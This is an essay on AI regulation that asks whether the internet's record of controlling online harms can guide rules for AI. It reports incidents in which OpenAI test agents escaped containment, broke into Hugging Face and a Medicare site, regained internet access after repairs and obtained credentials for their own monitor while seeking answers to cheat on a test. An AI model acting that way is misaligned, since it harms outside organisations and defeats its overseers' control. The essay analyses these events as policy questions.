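The table sets out which of the main rules bind developers and who checks them.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Only where a law says developers must follow them | Mostly the developer | Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission has sent requests for information |
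| EU ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | Yes, since 2 December | National authorities and the AI Office | Draft guidelines are open for comment |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The state attorney general | Penalties can reach $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A new state office | Not yet in effect |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | External auditors | Six technology companies have signed |
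| Federal practices for AI control incidents | No | Nobody | Agencies published them on 16 October |

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (half the DSA's maximum) or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. It planned formal proceedings against both companies for December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for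 information.

The Commission may struggle to show that the Act applies. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the Act exempts some research. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This reading would help a regulator respond to a break-in more than prevent one, because the developer would come under the rules only once its containment had failed. The people Bloomberg spoke to suggested a broader reading, in which the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

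An amending law in force since July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems used in areas such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules apply from August 2028. The same law added the ban on tools that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the ban if its system exists to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system without much technical work and the safeguards do not reliably prevent this. Terms of service that merely forbid making such material would probably not be enough of a safeguard.

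That rule governs how a developer builds a product, so a16z's principle of regulating use and not development would rule it out. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the DSA to question Apple, Google and Meta about such tools on their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Here the state layer for AI relies on the older state layer for the internet and on the same intermediaries.

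In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. The law makes a voluntary document enforceable, but the company still writes the framework and may revise it by publishing the new version with reasons. A law of this kind would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

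SB 53 also defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but it may not cover a break-in that injures nobody. The developer must report to the state but has no duty to tell the organisation whose computers the agent entered. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois legislators have also addressed the most capable models in SB 315.

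The White House accord calls for its signatories to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. On the same day in September, two senators introduced S. 5601, which would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security within 72 hours. The Vanguard USA notes that the bill has gone to a committee and is not law. None of these American measures would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or Services Australia anything.

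### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. It ended the intrusion two days later with the help of an open-weight model from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI's own report shows that its staff had several earlier chances to stop the agents:

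1. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who later handled the security response did not grasp that this was going on.
2. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that the test could continue.
3. On 5 July another alert led to the discovery that agents had taken over the internal software. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
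4. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack, but as a customer who wanted to know whether its own data was safe.
5. On 19 July a further alert revealed agents at work inside OpenAI's network. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them were ones it had already replaced because of the attack.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. Both claims are accurate, but OpenAI's discovery came three days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

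OpenAI took longer still to shut everything down. It stopped the test on 20 July, reported that the model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, and then found one more copy running on 29 July. It has since promised stricter isolation for tests, tighter control over model weights, a central process for responding to incidents, and more automated checks of the reasoning that models write out as they work.

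### How long discovery took

| Incident | Who noticed | When the affected party knew | When the public knew | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | Of the attack, while it was under way; of its source, after 9 days | Of the attack, after 5 days; of its source, after 10 | OpenAI shut down the model and tightened its testing |
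| Medicare site, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 11 September, after 84 days | Late September, after about 14 weeks | OpenAI promised immediate notice; Australia set up a taskforce |
| DSEwiki | Outside researchers | – | 4 September | OpenAI published its disclosure framework |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic disclosed the cases | – | 30 July, after up to four months | Anthropic halted some tests and training for several weeks |
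| Open-source project, July | The project's maintainer | On reviewing the code | – | The maintainer rejected the code |

The dates for Anthropic come from the Anadolu Agency's report on the company's July 2026 announcement, and the information about the halt comes from a post the company published on 31 August. Google's Gemini was involved in another such incident during a test in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said one of its models hacked a real system before release.

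The Medicare case is the most useful for judging disclosure rules because its delay can be divided into the time the developer took to discover the breach, the time it then took to send a notice, and the time before somebody read it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so discovery took at most 54 days. OpenAI emailed the notice on 10 September, at least 29 days after discovery, and Services Australia read it about a day and a half later.

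If a 72-hour limit like the one in S. 5601 had applied, N would have fallen to 3 days, and Services Australia would have learned of the breach after about 58 days instead of 84. About two-thirds of the delay would have remained, because a reporting deadline starts only when the developer knows there is something to report. In the Hugging Face case, N was less than a day, so the same rule would have changed nothing.

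Australia caused some of the delay. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is the government's specialist body for AI safety, heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

OpenAI explains its share by saying it wanted to understand the facts first. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' work as far back as November 2025. The Australian government is considering a law that would make such reports compulsory, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

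### Contained, or discovered late?

On the more hopeful reading, existing defences and disclosure habits worked. Hugging Face caught the intruders within days. According to The Record, it found that they had reached limited internal data and several credentials, but saw no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records in Australia. A volunteer maintainer turned away bad code by reading it, which is how open-source projects have always protected themselves. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls OpenAI's supervision a colossal failure in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gives the company some credit for going public quickly once it knew.

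OpenAI adds that the models had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells. It repeated the test and found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its automatic reviewer, when run on records of the incident, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are the company's own measurements, made after the incident. If they are right, OpenAI already had the technology to prevent the attack but had not switched it on for the test.

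The agents got far before anyone stopped them, which supports a less hopeful reading. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Those secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool meant to catch the agents. Staff had seen the first signs more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

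Discovery also depended heavily on the developer. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. In late July it had described only "a small number of cases" beyond Hugging Face, in which models used other people's exposed login details, and the list grew because OpenAI kept looking. Some of the later notices may concern trivial matters, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still calls Hugging Face the most severe case it has found.

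Rules meant to stop misuse also hindered the defence. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and tried to analyse them with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material, so it used an open-weight model instead. The openness that worries many people helped the victim in this case. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that the affair could be presented as a victory for AI in cybersecurity, but rejects attempts to play down a case of an AI going rogue.

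The damage was small, but that is poor evidence that the defences were strong. By OpenAI's account, the agents were looking for answers so they could cheat on a test, and they had no reason to demand a ransom or wreck servers. An intruder with the same access and a worse purpose could have done far more damage in two days. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

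The evidence on discovery favours the second reading. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff and AI tools, noticed what had happened, but a government agency with a round-the-clock cyber security centre did not. Custom and institutions worked well once somebody knew, but they gave most victims no way of finding out.

The developer's willingness to search therefore matters a lot, and searching is expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records. A company that searched less thoroughly would save money and have fewer break-ins to report. Anthropic told the Sydney inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. Its agents may have behaved better there than OpenAI's, but outsiders can't conclude that without knowing how thoroughly each company searched.

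## Which differences between the internet and advanced AI matter?

A difference between the internet and AI matters only if it removes something that made the internet's defences work. People who reject the internet as a precedent usually point to one of five differences, all of them at least partly true. AI could do harm on a scale that leaves no room for trial and error. Its abilities may be growing faster than institutions can respond. AI agents act on their own, a few companies control the most capable models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

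### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that past experience still applies to AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society.

They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because after researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to rearrange their production lines first. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool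 for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse downstream of the model, where attackers try to use its output. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or phishing, and the model that writes it lacks the context to distinguish the two. Mail filters and browser warnings work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Rescorla (2026), an engineer who helped write the web's encryption standards, also thinks it is "not practical" to stop sophisticated users from misusing models.

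The two therefore prefer making society better able to absorb harm and keep working (resilience) to limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation). Licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models are forms of nonproliferation. They think nonproliferation would fail, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, and would leave everyone dependent on a few firms. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help even if their view of AI is wrong. They admit that encouraging open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

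Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, separate two arguments that many readers had combined. They say that one can accept their view of the economy without accepting their view of safety. The journalist Derek Thompson did so, and he thinks AI's unpredictable abilities may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Replying to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore gives no protection against misuse, and the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

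By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had shifted their emphasis further towards reform. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for "dramatic institutional change" and describes resilience as the most neglected defence. A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *AI is not normal technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion does not follow, because gradual effects would not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. But the critic thinks their policies may be right, since an abnormal technology makes strong defences more urgent.

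### Harms too large to learn from

The internet's defences improved through failure. The Morris worm led to the first computer emergency response team, and Facebook began matching videos by their soundtracks after the Christchurch video got past its filters. A society can learn this way only if it can recover from the failures.

Defences that stop 99.9 per cent of attempts are good enough against spam but not against attempts to start an epidemic. If there are 1,000 independent attempts a year, and each would succeed unless stopped, the annual chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 10 attempts a year, it is about 1 per cent. To keep the chance at 1 per cent with 1,000 attempts, defences would have to stop 99.999 per cent of them.

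No single defence is likely to be that good, but combining several lets fewer attempts through. If three layers fail independently and each stops 90 per cent of the attempts that reach it, one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The last column of the table assumes that one attempt in 1,000 exploits a weakness common to every layer.

| Layers, each stopping 90 per cent | Chance of a success in a year, independent layers | Chance with a shared weakness |
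|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 4 | 10 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 1 per cent | 64 per cent |

If the layers share a weakness, adding more of them cannot bring the risk below 63 per cent. Something like this happened in the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a worm able to infect one could infect millions. AI could recreate the problem if a developer, a laboratory and a supplier of synthetic DNA all used the same model to recognise dangerous requests, because one trick might fool all three.

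The assumption that every attempt would succeed unless stopped is too pessimistic for biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker must also obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that manuals don't teach. If a plan has five difficult steps, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about once in 400 attempts (0.3^5 = 0.24 per cent). If AI doubles the chance at one step, the overall chance only doubles. But if AI raises the chance at every step to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises thirteenfold, to 3.1 per cent. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with the laboratory work as well as the reading.

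The evidence on that is thin. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In mid-2025, a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those who had only the internet, a difference well within the range of chance. The trial tested beginners with older models, while Anthropic was describing skilled groups with a newer one, so both findings could be right. *Converging Risks*, a 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, describes AI's performance on scientific tasks as "uneven and context-dependent".

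Severe harms are also rarer, so defenders have less data on them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends extending the methods banks use against fraud to power grids, where a model trained on normal readings could flag odd voltages before equipment fails. Such a model can be trained without examples of attacks, but the operator needs real attacks to measure how many it misses. A bank sees thousands of real frauds a day and can count the ones it missed, while a grid operator may see no serious attack for years.

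Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, grants that misuse of advanced models could cause mass deaths, but her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She prefers resilience. She may be right, but the internet's record can't confirm it, because spam filters and fraud departments have never had to stop every attempt.

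### The pace of growth and the pace of institutions

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In its January 2026 figures, that length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later readings by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic suggest that it doubles about every four months. Private institutions for dealing with online harms took about three years to appear, and legislators took seven or more. Over three years, task length would grow 512-fold if it doubled every four months, or about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months, which is METR's estimate for the years since 2019.

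It is easy to read too much into these figures. A model that fails half the time is of limited use to a hospital, but it may still be useful to a criminal who can try again. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a correction to its method in March cut recent models' results by up to 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that much can be learned about real work from tests of this kind. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could practise law.

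In cybersecurity, the gap between tests and real use has narrowed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* repeats Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos to find a way into a system overnight and woke to a working exploit. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the model might combine five separate flaws in one program into a single attack. Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2* quotes Anthropic's documentation, in which the company reports that the model found unknown flaws with minimal human steering. All of these claims come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and Platformer notes that AI laboratories' alarming announcements can serve as marketing.

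The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, disputes that Mythos was such a leap. It cites researchers who used a mid-tier open-weight model, with software to coordinate several agents, to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser. If that is right, Mythos is less exceptional than Anthropic implied, but the ability to find serious flaws is already more widespread.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply comes from the history of hacking tools. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These programs have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Earlier, internet worms had "completely upset" the balance for a time, and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites. Companies recovered without anyone having to restrict access to computers. They paid people who reported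 flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes more quickly.

This history is more reassuring about the outcome than about the transition. Finding a flaw may now take one night, but the owners of affected machines still have to install the fix, which for Log4j may take a decade. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, argues more broadly in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) that our systems suit "more human paces of cognition". He expects AI to find loopholes in other systems of rules as it has in software.

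Slow adoption thus gives workers time to adjust, but it also weakens security by leaving a rural hospital, for example, running old software while its attackers use the latest AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as especially exposed, and they don't expect the transition to be smooth.

### Systems that act on their own

Law and custom restrain people partly because people have something to lose. A spammer can lose his bank account, and an engineer can lose the respect of colleagues. Police cannot arrest an AI agent, so they have to rely on the people who build and run it, and on technical limits to what it can access.

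The Morris worm is a precedent for software that goes further than its author intended. But the worm used only the few methods Morris had given it, so engineers could stop it by closing the security holes those methods relied on. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, regained access to the internet a day after the company made repairs and resumed testing in July 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can control AI without approving every action or building a perfectly obedient system. Engineers can give a program access only to what its task requires, a principle called least privilege. They can also make its actions reversible and add circuit breakers. Stock exchanges adopted such breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010 to halt trading when prices move too far. The pair also think organisations test systems before trusting them. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible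 tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do.

The break-ins of 2026 expose a weakness in that last argument, because they happened during tests, before anybody had decided to trust the agents. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, went further, arguing that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developers now let agents use tools during tests, so an agent under test can reach a stranger's server. It is unclear how the principle of regulating use and leaving development alone, which a16z also holds, applies in such a case.

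The rest of their argument holds up better. OpenAI had not restricted its agents' access tightly enough, which is an ordinary security failure with known remedies, and Hugging Face's defences ended the intrusion. Most of the methods for controlling agents already exist, but it is less certain that developers will use them when doing so slows down a test.

### A few powerful developers

The US government paid for the early internet, and federal agencies defined its protocols. *Nobody’s Blueprint* (Kim, 2026) argues that this left governments with ways to influence the technology after private firms arrived in the 1990s. AI companies built the foundations of their technology with private money, and industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024. So governments have less influence over AI than they had over the internet, and they know less about where it is going.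 Kim adds that the developers don't fully know either, because they discover what a model can do after building it.

Kim's history explains technical coordination better than it explains the control of online harms. Public design of the early protocols did nothing to stop spam, and a protocol that let senders write any return address made it worse. Private mail providers and card networks did most to reduce it. Kim's remedy also suggests that governments can govern a technology they didn't build. In the 1990s they set conditions for genetically modified crops that companies had developed, and made somebody responsible for proving the crops safe.

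Market concentration can help, as it did when the largest mailbox providers made bulk senders authenticate their mail. A few AI developers could agree on a safeguard just as quickly, but they would have to restrain their own products, whereas the mailbox providers were protecting their users from outsiders.

Anthropic gave Mythos to a consortium of dozens of organisations so that they could find and repair flaws first. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) accept that the company may mean well but object to leaving such decisions to "the internal judgment of its creators". A hospital outside the consortium, for example, had no say in who received protection first.

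Other writers fear that government control would make concentration worse. In 2023 Howard argued that people with a full model would always have far more power than people limited to a supervised service, and that a licensing board could become the most powerful body in the world. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could favour a few companies and American agencies while drawing money away from weak computer systems. These objections apply mainly to rules about who may build or use AI, and less to a rule that lets outsiders inspect a developer's work, which is closer to what Schneier and Lie ask for.

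### Copies that nobody can recall

People have always been able to copy software, and the American government has tried to stop them before. It restricted exports of encryption, proposed giving itself a way into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this history as a warning against controlling AI models the same way.

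Published attack code is a closer comparison to open-weight AI models than encryption, which mostly protects people. Nobody could recall the code that exploited Log4j, but once a company had repaired its servers, the code no longer worked on them. An open-weight model that can find software flaws remains useful to an attacker after every repair because it can look for another flaw. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, there may be nothing comparable to repair.

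How much a restriction achieves depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at "at most a few months". Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the security firm Corridor, told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" after Mythos. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of about three months across many tests. The gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

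A six-month delay is useful if defenders can finish something in that time. A software company can repair hundreds of flaws in six months, but a hospital can't replace its equipment, and the delay makes little difference to a legislature that takes seven years to pass a statute. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and they regard chip export controls as a modest measure. They object to making restriction the main defence, because one cheaper training method could defeat it.

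Open copies also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it was attacked and closed models would not analyse the attack. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that the reaction against open models after Mythos drew a simple policy from unknowns, and that this policy could weaken cyber defences. It recalls similar alarm when OpenAI withheld an earlier model. That alarm was premature, but a warning about a much more capable model could still be right.

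### Where somebody could intervene

Banks were a better chokepoint for spam than domain registrars because spammers needed them for every sale and found them harder to replace. AI's possible chokepoints differ on the same test, which is whether wrongdoers must keep using them and have few alternatives.

| Chokepoint | What it can observe | When a wrongdoer needs it | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
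| Mail providers | Each message | For every message | Texts and social media |
| Card networks' banks | Each payment | For every sale | Bank transfers, cryptocurrency |
| Chip makers | The buyer | Once per purchase | Resale, rented or older chips |
| Large AI developers | Each request to a hosted model | For every request | Open-weight models |
| Cloud hosts | The customer and the computing power used | While renting | Another host, or a private machine |
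| Model-sharing sites | The model and who uploads it | Once per download | Another site, or a private copy |

Chips are the nearest thing AI has to a physical bottleneck, though Kapoor and Narayanan think nothing in AI compares with the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. Howard predicted in 2023 that restrictions on computing power would fail because people could link their gaming computers to train a model together. The leading models of 2026 still come from companies with huge data centres, so chips limit who can train one. They have much less effect on who can run a finished model, and a chip maker can't see how customers use the chips it has sold.

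Large AI developers are the closest equivalent to email providers, because they can monitor each request and close an account immediately. OpenAI has disrupted dozens of abuse networks this way. But a developer often sees only part of a plan, while an email provider can filter complete messages. Someone preparing a fraud can ask one company for a sales letter and another for a website, and neither request has to look suspicious.

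Cloud hosts see less than developers do. They know who is paying and how much computing power the customer uses, which could reveal a very large training run. Running a model takes far less computing power and can look like any other business software. A host can cut off a customer as quickly as McColo's carriers did, but McColo's customers found other hosts within months.

Model-sharing sites have already had to make such decisions. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from the most notorious section of the message board 4chan. He had it post there more than 30,000 times, and he put the model, GPT-4chan, on Hugging Face for anyone to download. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes what followed. Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue,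 criticised the model but offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the tools that let beginners run it with a click. The staff eventually blocked access altogether.

Gorwa and Veale think models are harder to moderate than posts because, as one user complained, "a model is a tool". A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks the rules. A model may contain illegal material memorised in training, and it can produce harmful output that nobody has yet requested. Its uploader may have made it for research into hate speech. The sites that host models have responded with licences that forbid certain uses, limits on who may download a model, and automatic checks, many of them flawed.

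Fingerprinting works less well for AI models than it did for terrorist videos. A site can recognise an exact copy of a banned model, but a little further training changes the model's numbers and so its fingerprint. Model-sharing sites are therefore more like registrars than banks. They can still reduce the number of attempts at misuse, because a bored teenager may give up if the download is missing, but a determined group will find a copy elsewhere.

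### Do all such comparisons mislead?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet would object to using the internet as a precedent for regulating AI. In *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), they argue that policymakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Each comparison brings its own rules, and the rules conflict. Similarly, American authorities classify Bitcoin as property for tax and as a commodity for trading, while other digital assets can count as securities. The EU's AI Act also borrows partly from product safety law and partly from the regulation of intermediaries.

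One proposal is to treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It is based on the power that systems already exercise when they choose job applicants, approve loans and decide what people read, and does not depend on AI being conscious or deserving rights. Laws that compare AI to a tool focus on individuals who suffered a particular wrong, so they miss effects on public debate or on who holds power.

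The criticism works well against careless comparisons. If legislators assume that AI is a kind of social media platform, they will write rules about deleting posts, and those rules would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that institutions normally learn by analogy, often successfully. Their own solution also depends on an analogy, since they take the separation of powers and federalism from constitutions written to restrain people. A constitution can restrain a president because he wants to stay in office and out of prison, and it isn't obvious what would replace those motives in an AI system.

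The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) presents Narayanan's opposing view that AI is similar enough to past technologies for them to provide a road map. Neither view has to be right about every harm. Unlike a comparison between "the internet" and "AI" as wholes, a comparison between a mail filter and a filter for AI-written mail rests on a known mechanism, and anybody can check whether that mechanism still works.

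### Which AI harms the internet's record covers

| AI harm | What the internet's record offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written spam and phishing | A great deal: the same filters face many small attempts | Little, unless AI defeats the filters |
| Scams using cloned voices or faces | A good guide, mostly to failure | Defences when the victim means to pay |
| Sexual images and propaganda made with AI | Methods for copies of known material | A reliable way to recognise new material |
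| AI-assisted hacking | Private disclosure, shared warnings, repairs | Repairs that keep pace with discovery |
| Agents that leave a test or exceed their instructions | Response teams and limits on access | Ways for victims to learn what happened |
| Biological attacks with AI's help | Very little | Defences that can't afford one failure |
| Loss of control over a far more capable system | Almost nothing | Any comparable case |
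| Job losses and concentrated power | Little, because there may be no wrongdoer to stop | Institutions outside internet government |

Like the old harms, those in the first five rows happen often enough for defenders to learn from them, and society usually recovers from each. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, expects such damaging AI incidents to become a lasting part of life. He argues that a country's success with AI will depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the damage they cause. Most countries already treat online fraud this way.

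Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars, where companies with weaker safety practices mostly did worse in the market, with social media, where they did not. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media does, so the companies suffer less for it. A cloned voice used in a fraud may be just as hard to trace to the firm whose software produced it.

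Governments can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restricting powerful models and still act on these more familiar harms. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives laws on deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs as examples. Regulators can write such laws without first deciding whether AI will ever escape human control.

Biological attacks are a harder problem because AI may increase both the number of people who attempt one and the share who can carry it out. If 10 attempts a year became 100 and defences still stopped 99.9 per cent of them, the annual chance of a successful attack would rise from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent. Laboratory safety and the control of dangerous materials, where governments have long restricted access before anything goes wrong, are better precedents for this problem.

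## What does the internet's record recommend for AI rules?

People who accept the internet as a precedent draw conflicting policies from it. Milton Mueller concludes that governments should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves. Konstantinos Komaitis wants governments to build testing institutes and connect them. Rebecca Coyne wants American states to keep writing their own AI laws. They disagree partly because each starts from a different part of the internet's record.

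### Regulating uses

In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, Mueller argues that "artificial intelligence" is not a single technology but a varied set of machine-learning programs running on a worldwide system of connected computers. He divides that system into data, computing power, networks and software. He uses three short case studies to show that large machine-learning applications have been in use since the rise of the internet and have raised the same worries people now have about AI. After examining five proposals for governing AI, he concludes that real authority over its capabilities would require control of all four parts of the system, or "total control of distributed computing". He prefers rules for particular applications. For example, a bank that used a model to refuse loans would be accountable under lending law, whichever model it used.

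Mueller's policy also rests on a judgement about risk. In *The Myth of AGI*, he traces fears of catastrophe from human-level AI to three related fallacies. Someone who thinks a single misuse could kill millions will be less willing to wait until it happens to apply the law.

The online harms show how far rules about use have worked:

| Harm | Law against the misuse | What reduced the harm | Who did it |
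|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | CAN-SPAM and state laws | Filters, sender checks, fines on pill sellers' banks | Mail providers and card networks |
| Stolen cards | Criminal law | Chips, passcodes, checks on odd spending | Card issuers, which the law made liable |
| Scams the victim pays | Criminal law | Name checks, for some of them | Banks |
| Terrorist content | Criminal law | Fingerprint matching, suspended accounts | Large platforms |
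| Security flaws | Laws against hacking | Repairs | The software's maker |

All these misuses were illegal, but punishing the culprits was never the main reason the harm fell. That counts against the simplest version of the policy, in which the law forbids bad uses and the police enforce it. It counts much less against Mueller's version, because mail providers and card issuers govern an application, and they reduced the harm without anyone licensing computers or controlling networks.

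Security flaws fit his policy worst, because the maker has to repair the product whatever the customer uses it for. Similarly, the developer of a widely used AI model can correct a dangerous weakness once, while the regulators of banking, medicine and transport would each have to find it and work around it. AI agents also cross application boundaries, since the same agent may answer mail, buy goods and write code. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so no regulator of applications would have been responsible for them.

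Not every rule about models requires total control. California's SB 53 makes a few large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't regulate data or networks. Mueller's argument is stronger when a government wants to make some ability unavailable to everyone. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the government would have to police private computers to do that. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller warns that centralising power to this extent could backfire on the people who propose it.

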